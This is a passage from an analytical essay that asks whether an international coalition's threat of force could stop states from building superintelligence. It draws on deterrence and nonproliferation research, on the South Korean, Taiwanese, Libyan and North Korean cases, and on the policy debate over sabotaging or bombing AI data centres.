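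The same gap in the record can also make a threat look more effective than it was. If 13 of the 15 quiet governments lost interest for reasons of their own, the threat worked on only three of the seven that were still interested, but the visible record would look the same.

Political scientists faced this problem when they studied attempts by one country to deter an attack on another. Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, examined 54 cases from 1900 to 1980. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with the country it was protecting, and when the local military balance was in its favour. A formal alliance made no systematic difference. In a later version of their data, they counted 34 successes in 58 crises, or almost 60 per cent. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, accepted only 10 of the cases as real attempts at deterrence,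 and thought that at most two of those had succeeded.

Huth and Russett agreed with Lebow and Stein on what deterrence was, but they used different evidence to identify it. Huth and Russett judged a government's intentions by its statements and troop movements, while Lebow and Stein wanted historical evidence that the attacker had seriously meant to attack and the defender to fight. The one solid deterrence success Lebow and Stein found was an American warning that kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964. Huth and Russett replied that even this case didn't qualify, because the United States had threatened to suspend aid rather than use force.

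Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argued that the stricter test would lower the success rate however well deterrence works. A challenger assesses the defender before it starts a crisis. If the defender obviously cares about the issue, only a challenger that badly wants change will go ahead, and such a challenger is hard to stop. Threats made after a crisis has begun should therefore fail most often when they are most credible. By discarding the half-hearted threats, Lebow and Stein kept the cases most likely to end in failure. Fearon's argument is mainly deductive, illustrated with several cases from the data. It explains how the two counts could differ so much but doesn't establish the true rate. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which presents a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985, adds compromise as an outcome between success and failure.

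The declaration could therefore be working well even if every state the coalition openly confronted refused to back down. The coalition's voters would see only the refusals and might decide that the policy had failed.

### What sanctions threats prevented

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) looks for overlooked successes of sanctions in the nuclear record. In 1976 and 1977, the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in certain nuclear technology without international safeguards. The technology included two ways to produce material for a bomb: enrichment, which concentrates uranium, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

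Nicholas Miller of Brown University reports that nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. He reasoned that the threat of American sanctions would make governments that depended on the United States hesitate to start a programme. Governments with little to lose would go ahead anyway, so the United States would end up imposing sanctions on the states least likely to respond to them. He tested this on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American sanctions. He found that since the late 1970s, sanctions had deterred dependent states from starting programmes but had failed to halt programmes already under way.

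Other changes in the same years could explain some of the decline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, suppliers tightened their controls on nuclear exports, and the Soviet Union restrained its allies. The comparison between dependent and independent states is stronger evidence than the timing, because a general loss of interest in the bomb should have appeared in both groups. But states that depended on the United States often had its protection too, which gave them less need for a bomb.

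During the Cold War, 12 of the 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, explains that they did so because a state in danger can never be sure its protector will stay. He argues that to stop such a state from building a bomb, the protector has to threaten to leave if the state builds one and promise to stay if it doesn't.

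Gerzhoy's evidence comes from West Germany between 1954 and 1969. The United States had stationed hundreds of thousands of soldiers there and let West German troops handle American nuclear weapons, but the government in Bonn still wanted its own. By Gerzhoy's account, it gave up that goal only under American threats combined with assurances. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, found the history convincing but asked how much assurance was enough. When President Johnson's administration dropped a plan for a nuclear force under shared allied control, Bonn became interested in a bomb again, even though the American troops were still there. Miller also wondered why Bonn had not seen the pressure coming, and suggested that the United States had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s. A new coalition would also lack that reputation, so it should expect some states to test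 its threats early on.

Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, gives the United States less credit. He doubts that threatening to withdraw American protection can turn back an ally that is seeking the bomb because it fears losing that protection. He thinks economic and technological pressure works better. He notes that Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976 without much American pressure, after its leaders had obtained reassurances and decided that the treaty was in Japan's interest. He also argues, against Miller, that American officials pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so other countries may not have learned much from those cases. That is a fair point about the two cases, but the laws Congress passed were public, so other governments could read them even if they knew nothing about either case.

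### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea depended heavily on the United States. In the 1960s it hosted more than 50,000 American troops, along with American nuclear weapons. Troop numbers fell by a third in the early 1970s, and President Park Chung-hee's government began putting resources into building a bomb. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) dates the first American intelligence about the plans to the autumn of 1974. Park reportedly told his scientists to build bombs by 1977, according to History News Network's *Secret South Korean Nuclear Weapons Program Created Anxiety in Washington in Mid-1970s*.

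South Korea had arranged to buy a small reprocessing plant from France. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Lodal and Elliott described to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger how the American embassy might respond. The embassy would ask Seoul to drop the plant in return for some support, and point out that South Korea otherwise risked losing American help with nuclear power. The most immediate risk was to an American loan for South Korea's second power reactor. A document in the National Security Archive puts the credits at $249 million and reports that the chairman of a congressional subcommittee warned that the loan would probably not go ahead if South Korea did not give up the plant.

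Seoul did not give in quickly. In November, Habib and Lord (1975) told Kissinger in *Korean Reprocessing* that South Korea still meant to buy the plant, which could produce enough plutonium for several bombs a year if the country abandoned its treaty obligations. The options they gave him ranged from stronger opposition to accepting the plant and trying to limit the risk. One American diplomat wrote in a cable, also in the National Security Archive, that the Koreans resented the "arm-twisting" and that he was reluctant to force a confrontation with Park.

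History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* describes how the Canadian and French governments helped the United States, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. If France had insisted on the sale, the United States would have had to rely on its own pressure alone. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* adds that the United States threatened to break the alliance over Park's nuclear ambitions, which lasted beyond 1975.

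They revived when President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops. In 1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could solve the problem by giving South Korea the same nuclear protection as Japan, which it already had. The ambassador was exasperated, but the scientist had evidently not grasped a promise that American officials thought was obvious. Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal, but Lanoszka notes that South Korea went on breaking its safeguards agreements into the early 1980s.

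China, Taiwan's enemy across the strait, tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. Taiwan also had reason to think that its protector, the United States, was abandoning it after it lost its United Nations seat to Beijing in 1971 and Nixon visited China in 1972. Taiwan bought a Canadian research reactor well suited to making plutonium and secretly began work on reprocessing. The United States supplied Taiwan's weapons and the fuel for its nuclear power stations, and could have withheld both. After American protests in 1976, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to give up reprocessing, and American officials returned the next year with a longer list of demands.

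The work started again in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. Under renewed American pressure, Taiwan shut down the reactor for good.

Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* offers an explanation for why pressure stopped the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes when it has stopped so few others. A dependent state may start a programme because it underestimates the sanctions it will face, and can still abandon it once it understands them. Many countries would be in a similar position with AI, because they depend on foreign chips. But South Korea and Taiwan both tried again after promising to stop. The United States had years to notice, and in Taiwan it had an informer near the top of the programme. With ASI, it would have to detect every attempt, possibly within months.

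### Libya

Muammar Qaddafi had wanted a nuclear weapon since the 1970s, for prestige and as protection against Israel and the United States. In the late 1990s his government began buying centrifuges from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. Libya was not an American ally, so the United States had no protection to withdraw. But the United States had kept American oil companies out of Libya for years, and UN sanctions for the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie had hurt the Libyan economy further.

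Libyan officials approached Britain and the United States in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. In October the United States and its partners intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made the programme hard to deny. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American aircraft removed the most sensitive equipment the following month. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

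Supporters of the Iraq war credited the invasion with persuading Libya to give up its nuclear weapons program. Critics pointed out that Libya had offered to give up its chemical weapons in secret talks in 1999, when no invasion was imminent, and had settled the Lockerbie dispute in stages in return for sanctions relief. Both explanations are plausible, since fear may have hurried a bargain that Qaddafi already wanted. He was also giving up less than it seemed, because much of the equipment was still in crates and Libya was years from a bomb.

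In February 2011 Libyans rose against Qaddafi. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft bombed his army for seven months until rebels captured and killed him in October. Western governments had not promised to protect him from an uprising when he agreed to disarm in 2003, and he would probably not have had a working bomb by 2011 even if he had kept his nuclear programme. Other governments nonetheless concluded that giving it up had left him vulnerable. North Korea's foreign ministry said within days of the first air strikes that the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya defenceless, and its state media still cited Qaddafi's fate after a nuclear test five years later.

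The draft agreement bans using Protective Actions to change a regime, but Qaddafi's fall would make that ban harder to trust. NATO's 2011 mandate in Libya did not include removing him either. Russia and China, which had let the UN resolution pass by abstaining, complained that NATO had stretched it. If they joined a coalition against ASI, they would be asking a defector to trust the same kind of limit that they accuse their partners of ignoring in Libya.

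The assurance must also cover the benefits a state expects for complying. Miller (2019) recommends quick, worthwhile sanctions relief, with clear rules about what business is legal afterwards. He also thinks the United States could put non-proliferation ahead of its other disputes with a country, whereas it has usually expected changes on several issues before lifting sanctions. A coalition might be similarly tempted to withhold AI services from a state that had given up its chips but was behaving badly in some other way.

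### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but inspectors found in 1992 that it had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. It had lost its Soviet patron and faced a richer South Korea backed by American troops, so its leaders had strong reasons to want a bomb. In the spring of 1994 it began unloading reactor fuel that contained enough plutonium for several weapons.

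The Clinton administration sought UN sanctions, reinforced its troops in South Korea and considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. It had thousands of guns near the border, some within range of Seoul, a city of about 10 million people. The United States had almost no trade with North Korea, so it had little to withhold, and China was unwilling to pressure its neighbour to the point of collapse.

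In June former president Carter flew to Pyongyang and brought back an offer to freeze the programme. Under an agreement signed in October, North Korea stopped producing plutonium and admitted inspectors, in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and the prospect of better relations. The freeze lasted eight years, but during that time the reactors fell far behind schedule and North Korea secretly bought enrichment technology. In 2002 the Bush administration confronted North Korea over enrichment, the oil shipments stopped, and it expelled the inspectors. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

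Since then North Korea has endured repeated UN sanctions, some of them severe. It had carried out five more tests by September 2017. That summer President Trump threatened it with "fire and fury", and by early 2019 he had met Kim Jong Un twice without getting him to disarm.

Miller's theory explains why the sanctions failed, because North Korea is the kind of isolated state that sanctions are least likely to sway. It is more surprising that such a poor country managed to build nuclear weapons. Miller and Vipin Narang have written about why most theories of international relations did not account for this success, according to a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF. North Korea surely succeeded partly because an attack looked too dangerous in 1994, twelve years before it tested a nuclear weapon. A defector with conventional artillery near a large city might likewise deter the coalition without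 nuclear weapons.

### Why weaker states refuse

North Korea's defiance of a far stronger country is not very unusual. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 cases in which a state demanded a change from another state and threatened military force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 of them.

| Threats | Number | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41% |
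| Threatener had the larger military budget | 163 | 36% |
| Threatener did not have the larger budget | 47 | 60% |
| Only the threatener had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
| All other nuclear and non-nuclear pairings | 177 | 46% |
| Threatener mobilised or displayed forces | 162 | 50% |
| Threatener did neither | 48 | 13% |

Sechser attributes the poor record of strong states to their targets' worry that giving in will invite more demands. A powerful neighbour can easily come back with another demand, so the target has more reason to earn a reputation for stubbornness. Fearon's reasoning about crises suggests another explanation. A weak state already knows that the other side is stronger. If it has provoked a confrontation anyway, it has probably decided that it can bear the consequences, and it learns nothing new from being reminded of the other side's strength.

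Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, apply a similar idea to nuclear threats. They expect a large nuclear advantage to help when the target had not taken it into account before the crisis began. They put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent, higher than the 18 per cent in Sechser's table, though their figure measures something somewhat different. Sechser's figures are also raw comparisons, so they do not adjust for the possibility that strong states demand more than weak ones, or that governments mobilise troops mainly in the disputes they care about most.

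A coalition of great powers that told a small state to switch off a running data centre would be making this kind of demand from a position of great strength. The table gives the coalition reason to move forces visibly rather than rely on words, but no reason to think that its size alone would make the state comply.

Great powers rarely threaten each other in this way. Only 20 of the 242 pairings in Sechser's data are between major powers. One was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles under an American threat. President Kennedy had also promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. If the United States had to make China shut down an ASI project, it would probably need to offer comparable concessions.

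### Has enforcement "worked before"?

If Anyone Builds It argues that this method "has worked before". Its evidence is that more than eighty years have passed since the first atomic bomb without a large-scale nuclear war, and that humanity has managed the spread of nuclear weapons fairly well. The supplement cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as an example of enforcement, and suggests that another eighty years without ASI might well be enough.

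Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy thought that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. If Miller is even partly right, threats are one reason the number has stayed this low.

The nine nuclear states have refrained from using their weapons mainly because they fear retaliation or see no gain in it, without anyone having to enforce a ban on owning them. The absence of nuclear war is therefore not evidence that threats can keep states from building such weapons. If the declaration's premise is right, this kind of restraint would come too late once a state had built ASI.

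The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the strongest states keep their arsenals while they pressured weaker ones, whereas a ban on ASI would have to bind the United States and China first. The United States could threaten to withhold loans from South Korea, reactor fuel from Taiwan and military protection from West Germany, but no country has comparable leverage over the United States. The nearest equivalent is China's dependence on foreign chips and chip-making machines, and that dependence is shrinking as American export controls push China to make its own. By Miller's logic, a state that no longer depends on American technology will be harder to deter.

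Most importantly, the nuclear regime could continue after a failure. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that at least considered getting nuclear weapons, and ten states have built them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its six. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested bombs after the treaty came into force. Each test was a serious defeat, but the treaty survived and most countries kept obeying it. If the supplement's premise is right, nobody would survive the first comparable failure of a ban on ASI.

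Suppose ten states are seriously tempted to build ASI while the ban lasts, and the threat has a 95 per cent chance of deterring each of them, independently of the others. That would be an excellent record by nuclear standards, but the chance of deterring all ten would be only about 60 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the coalition would need a 99.5 per cent chance of deterring each state. The coalition could still try to stop a project after deterrence had failed, so the chance that deterrence fails is not the chance of extinction.

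The nuclear record may understate how well threats would work against ASI, for two reasons. First, South Korea, Taiwan and North Korea all faced enemies that might have invaded them, and a bomb would have made them safer. A leader who accepted the declaration's premise would not expect ASI to do the same. Second, the nuclear threats came mostly from the United States and were mostly economic, whereas the coalition would unite the great powers and threaten force from the start. No state seeking a bomb has faced such a threat, so nobody knows how states would respond to one.

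## Could the threat provoke the war or the race it is meant to prevent?

A government that expects an attack on its data centres may rush to finish before it happens, or hide its work so well that rivals assume it is dangerous. Those rivals may then bomb a harmless project. No state is publicly known to have attacked another to stop it from building ASI, so the arguments for and against these fears rest mostly on formal models of war.

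### Why a state might rather fight now

War damages both sides, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail. A country that is about to become much stronger can promise its neighbour good treatment, but once it is strong nobody can hold it to the promise. The neighbour can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. German generals reasoned this way in 1914, when they expected rearmament to make Russia too strong for them by about 1917, though historians disagree about how much this contributed to the war.

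Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that shifts in power are dangerous when they are large and rapid. Suppose states A and B share something worth 100 a year for ten years. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, which would cost each side 50 and give the winner everything. If B fights at once, it can expect 450 (half of 1,000, less 50). Now suppose A's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent after the first year. A can give B the whole 100 this year, but from next year B can count only on what it could win by fighting as the weaker side, which is 40 (a tenth of 900, less 50). B therefore attacks at once, because waiting is worth at most 140 to it.

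If A's chance of winning instead rises by 5 percentage points a year until it reaches 90 per cent, B never has a reason to attack, because A can compensate for each year's small loss by temporarily giving B a larger share, starting with 95 of the first 100. The same change in power causes a war if it happens in one year rather than eight.

ASI could shift the balance of power suddenly. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with fully automated AI research could leap far ahead of rivals that had been only months behind. They doubt that an American promise to use ASI peacefully would reassure Russia. They add that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of sabotaging the leaders' projects or stealing their best models.

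Supporters of the declaration fear that a government could lose control of its ASI. Bargaining over the results cannot fix this, because a government that has lost control cannot keep any promise about what the ASI will do, however sincerely it made the promise. In their view, the rivals have to stop the project and can negotiate only the terms on which the builder gives it up.

Those terms create a commitment problem of their own. Fearon pointed out that states find it hard to bargain over sources of power, because each concession weakens a state for the next round. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland, including islands in the Gulf of Finland. Finnish leaders refused, partly because they feared that Moscow would use the islands to press for more. The Soviet Union invaded, and Finland ended up losing more land than Stalin first demanded. A state that hands over its AI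 chips will similarly be weaker the next time the coalition wants something.

### When nobody can see who is building

In the example above, A grows stronger without deciding to, but a state has to decide to build ASI, and other states can try to deter that decision. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a decision of this kind, in which a state chooses whether to arm. If its rival can see the decision, the state doesn't arm because it knows it would be attacked, and there is no war. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence, as the United States and its allies did in Iraq in 2003.

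A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A target state can spend 10 on a secret project that would bring it a gain of 100 and its rival a loss of 100. The rival can strike, which always stops the project but leaves the rival 20 worse off and the target 50 worse off. If the target builds, the rival finds proof of the project with probability s, and it never finds false proof.

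With proof, the rival strikes, because 20 is less than 100. Suppose that it never strikes without proof. The target then gives up only if

(1 − s) × 100 − s × 50 ≤ 10

which means that s has to be at least 60 per cent. Below that, the target is tempted to build. If the rival responded by always striking, nobody would waste 10 on a doomed project, and the rival would be striking for no reason. Neither side can settle on a fixed policy, so each has to keep the other guessing. The table shows where they end up.

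| Chance that the rival finds proof of a real project | Chance that the target builds | Chance that the rival strikes if it has no proof | Chance that the rival attacks a state that isn't building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 86% | 65% |
| 40% | 29% | 75% | 53% |
| 50% | 33% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the rival has no proof, it is willing to strike if it sees a 20 per cent chance of a hidden project, since it would lose a fifth as much from a strike as from the project. Four out of five strikes made without proof therefore hit a state that wasn't building anything. Reducing the rival's loss from a strike makes such mistakes more likely. In the third row, cutting that loss from 20 to 10 would raise the chance of an attack on an innocent state from 40 per cent to 49 per cent.

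Real governments attack on suspicion far less often than those in the model, which leaves out voters, allies and scruples. They can also ask for an inspection before they bomb. The direction of the results is more useful than the percentages. A threat keeps the peace when monitoring is good and the threatened state knows it, but when monitoring is poor, the threat leads to secret projects and to attacks on states that have no such project.

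Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe added time to this kind of model in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). The project takes years, and the rival keeps revising its estimate of the builder's progress. The rival can tolerate an early project because war is destructive and success may be a long way off, but as its estimate rises, it has more reason to offer a deal or attack. A mistaken estimate can then cause a war even if the rival is right that a project exists. This would be a serious danger with ASI, because the builders themselves may not know how close they are.

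Most of this literature assumes that states know in advance how power will shift, whereas in *Peaceful Uncertainty* they have to estimate it from past and present strength. Commitment problems still cause wars in that model, but less often than in the older ones. So uncertainty can make war less likely or more likely. A government that doubts whether AI will transform the balance of power has a reason to wait, while one that is sure AI will do so, but can't tell who is building it, has a reason to strike.

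*Hedging for Better Bets* presents a dynamic model in which mild restrictions can also prevent war. A declining state wants to know whether a rising state is friendly, but a hostile one has reason to pretend. If the declining state contains the rising one in limited ways, a hostile state gains less by pretending, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. A permanent limit on chips might do the same for the coalition, since a state that wanted ASI would gain little by acting friendly while the limit kept it from building one. But good intentions would not be enough, because on the declaration's premise even a friendly government that built ASI could kill everyone by accident.

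### Hurry, hide or take up arms

A threat that fails to deter a builder may still change how it builds. Suppose a government values success at 100, destruction at -100, being stopped at -50, and not building at 0. A careful project takes 24 months and has a 5 per cent chance of ending in destruction, while a rushed one takes 12 months and has a 20 per cent chance. Without a threat, the careful project is worth 90 and the rushed one 60, so the government chooses the careful one.

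Suppose the coalition has a 4 per cent chance of stopping the project each month. The careful project then has only a 38 per cent chance of reaching the end, and its value falls to about 3. The rushed one has a 61 per cent chance and is worth about 17, so the government rushes. If the monthly chance of interception were 8 per cent, both projects would be worth less than nothing and the government would give up. On these figures, a threat half as strong as it needs to be is worse than no threat, because it raises the chance that the project ends in destruction from 5 per cent to 12 per cent.

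This result assumes that careful builders can make ASI fairly safe. Most proponents of the declaration don't believe that. If any ASI built with current methods would kill everyone, a rushed project is no deadlier than a careful one, and a 4 per cent monthly chance of interception lowers the chance that everyone dies from 100 per cent to 61 per cent. Anyone who thinks a few extra months of safety work could make the difference has much more reason to worry about a weak threat.

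A builder can also hide its project. In the table, if the target lowered the chance of detection from 60 per cent to 50, a stable peace would give way to frequent attacks on innocent states. But hiding is expensive, and if the secret project cost 25 instead of 10, the target would give it up even with a 50 per cent chance of detection. The cost of burying a data centre or dividing its chips among many sites is therefore an important part of the deterrent, and anything that made small sites more useful would weaken it.

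The third option is to make an attack more dangerous for the attacker. A nuclear-armed defector can deter even a coalition that is convinced of the danger, so a state that wanted ASI would have a reason to first get nuclear weapons or the protection of a state that had them. A declaration against ASI could therefore encourage the spread of nuclear weapons. The coalition would notice and might start a preventive war before the weapons were ready, so that it could still use force later to stop ASI.

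These responses also remove the coalition's milder options. A defector would probably protect itself first against hackers and disloyal staff, because they are the most likely threats. If it succeeded, the coalition would have to choose between bombing the project and letting it finish.

### The dispute over mutual sabotage

Most of the argument about these dangers concerns MAIM, under which the United States and China would keep developing AI and threaten each other's projects. Three RAND researchers, including Michael Mazarr, who wrote *Understanding Deterrence*, criticised it in 2025. They expected the two sides to watch each other obsessively, because neither could tell when the critical moment had come, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also thought that a side that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block the other's attack, which gives both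 a reason to race.

Mazarr later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. The nuclear peace depended on each side having weapons that would survive an attack, so that neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium," in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, both would prepare their AI industries and societies to withstand attacks and accidents.

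Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge over a long period, through many small steps, and to arrive in some fields well before others, so that no single moment would give one state absolute power. In Powell's terms, he expects the eight-year shift rather than the one-year shift, though he accepts that leaders might behave differently if they saw a single decisive threshold approaching. If he is right about the pace, he has a good answer to the fear of domination but a weaker one to the fear of losing control, because a promise not to attack would leave every project running.

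*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks, a lower bar than ASI. The strategy is meant to keep the United States out of strategic disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

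Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. Intelligence agencies spy on their rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it even when the stakes are low. MAIM would add warnings, agreed steps of escalation and inspections to what states would do anyway. The RAND researchers complain that MAIM's threats are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is both, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence.

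Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the temptation would exist even without an announced threat. But announcing the threat may not make anyone safer, because it also gives the target a stronger reason to protect itself. They would see a target that protected itself and refused to negotiate as belligerent.

Mazarr, however, recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI systems to keep the peace. If the United States did so and China reasoned as Hendrycks and Khoja do, China would see these precautions as preparations for a bid for dominance. States also have ordinary reasons to protect data centres, as the United Arab Emirates has had since Iran's drone attacks. Hardening is therefore poor evidence of a government's intentions, unless that government has already refused inspections that others accept.

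A state can discourage attacks on its AI projects by protecting them, threatening retaliation, or reassuring its rivals. Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, explains why these policies conflict. Leaving a project exposed can reassure rivals, but it also makes the project easier to attack. Sharing technology with rivals may make them less hostile but more able to do harm.

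Mueller thinks some measures avoid this trade-off, such as getting better at identifying who carried out a covert attack. He also doubts that a threat to retaliate in kind would deter a state that was losing the race, since it might sacrifice its own weaker project to wreck the leader's. But China might prefer to let the Americans win rather than attack, and then put the technology to better use than they did.

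In another chapter, Fearon argues that AGI would not change the situation enough to justify extreme measures. A state with AGI still couldn't safely invade or coerce a country with well-protected nuclear weapons, because no defence or first strike would be reliable enough. If he is right, the sudden shift in power behind the commitment problem he describes would be much smaller between the United States and China than many people suppose. His argument covers only what a state could do to its rivals with the technology, so it offers little reassurance to people who expect an ASI to escape its builders.

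Leaders may act on fears that experts consider exaggerated. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt states to attack over AGI. The newsletter Import AI reports that the risk of attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. It describes this as a trap for advisers, because explaining how powerful AI could become may make an attack more likely, but saying little leaves their governments unprepared.

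The coalition would face the same problem, since it can form only if leaders are convinced that ASI is deadly. That belief would make them willing to halt their own projects and also readier to bomb someone else's. But a danger that both sides believe in can also lead them to cooperate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that adding shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its builders intended, could create conditions for cooperation.

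### What players do in exercises

Tabletop exercises offer a little evidence about how people behave under such pressure. Players usually take the parts of governments and AI companies and announce their moves in turns, while a facilitator decides what happens. MIRI's essay on MAIM describes two such exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed but continued, and the situation remained stable. When the essay was written, its author had not seen a session in which spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes stopped AI development altogether.

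This is weak evidence, as the author acknowledges. The author doesn't report how many sessions there were or who played. If a facilitator decides how well an attack works, a finding that sabotage only causes delay may reflect the facilitator's opinion. The players also know that nobody will die if they misjudge the other side. Their readiness to use covert sabotage is more informative than the results of that sabotage, and it fits Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states would try sabotage without being told to.

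### A plan to stop only China

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026) shows how a one-sided version of the threat looks to the country it targets. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He considers what the United States might do if China were about to build AGI first, or had already done so.

One possibility is sabotage by infiltrators or hackers. Stokes writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Another is to destroy the data centres with missiles and bombs, which he says "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". He adds that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", as quoted in Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*.

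In the CNAS report, Stokes formally recommends that the US government run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene, though some headlines made the report sound like a call to bomb China. He also recommends talks with China about AGI, preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first, and measures to keep American technology from helping Chinese developers. The report also says that building AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, which makes it harder to justify the risk of bombing a nuclear power.

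The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, called the report highly inflammatory. It described talk of attacking civilian infrastructure as "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had turned into "fantasies of force". It also warned that supercomputers, chip plants and power grids anywhere could be attacked once somebody labelled them a strategic threat. The editorial gives some idea of how a Chinese official might read such plans, though it isn't a statement of government policy. A TechRadar writer asked whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres to protect itself.

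Stokes sensibly wanted officials to think about a dangerous choice before they faced it. But a published study of options can't include the private reassurances that might accompany a real policy, and China has no reason to assume there would be any. A Chinese planner who took the study seriously would have good reason to disperse China's data centres and improve their defences.

### What changes when the coalition has stopped too

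A coalition that had halted its own work would avoid part of this criticism. The Global Times would struggle to describe the declaration as American containment if China had signed it and American companies had stopped training large models. The members would have less reason to race one another, and a defector could not claim that it was only catching up with them. A state that was behind would also have no leading project to destroy in exchange for losing its own.

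Giving up chips would also be less dangerous than Finland's concessions, which would have strengthened the country threatening it. If every state gave up its chips at the same time, none would gain an AI advantage over the others. A small state's fears would not disappear, because the great powers would still have their armies.

Inspections would help to prevent wars that begin by mistake. In the table, attacks on innocent states stopped once the chance of detection reached 60 per cent, and resident inspectors could plausibly raise the chance of detection within the coalition's own members above a similar threshold. But they would not reveal what was happening in countries that had stayed out. Those countries would therefore face most of the danger of a mistaken attack, though many of them might have refused to join for reasons unrelated to ASI. The coalition could offer to inspect their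 data centres without asking them to sign anything, and a government with nothing to hide would have good reason to accept.

Under the halt, a determined builder would still have reasons to hurry, hide or arm itself. One of the RAND researchers' objections also applies in full, because a builder that finished before the coalition could act might be impossible for anyone to stop, whether or not the coalition's members had been racing.

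A halt could increase both the prize for a builder that broke away and the shift in power that the coalition had to fear. With everyone else stopped, the builder might gain a lead of years, rather than the few months it might gain over active competitors. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps says she thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race could be safer. A halt lasting decades would prolong that period, although inspections would remove some of the uncertainty. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that racing makes companies and governments neglect safety and could itself lead to violent conflict, which is a reason to prefer the halt.

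The danger of a breakaway depends partly on the breakout time. Under the draft agreement, if a member expelled the inspectors, the others might feel they had only weeks to decide whether to go to war. If the members had instead scrapped their chips and chip factories, the others could spend years on sanctions and negotiation before they had to consider an attack.

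## Would pre-emptive action be lawful?

On most readings of international law, the coalition could lawfully bomb a data centre to stop the training of a superintelligence only if the UN Security Council had authorised the attack.

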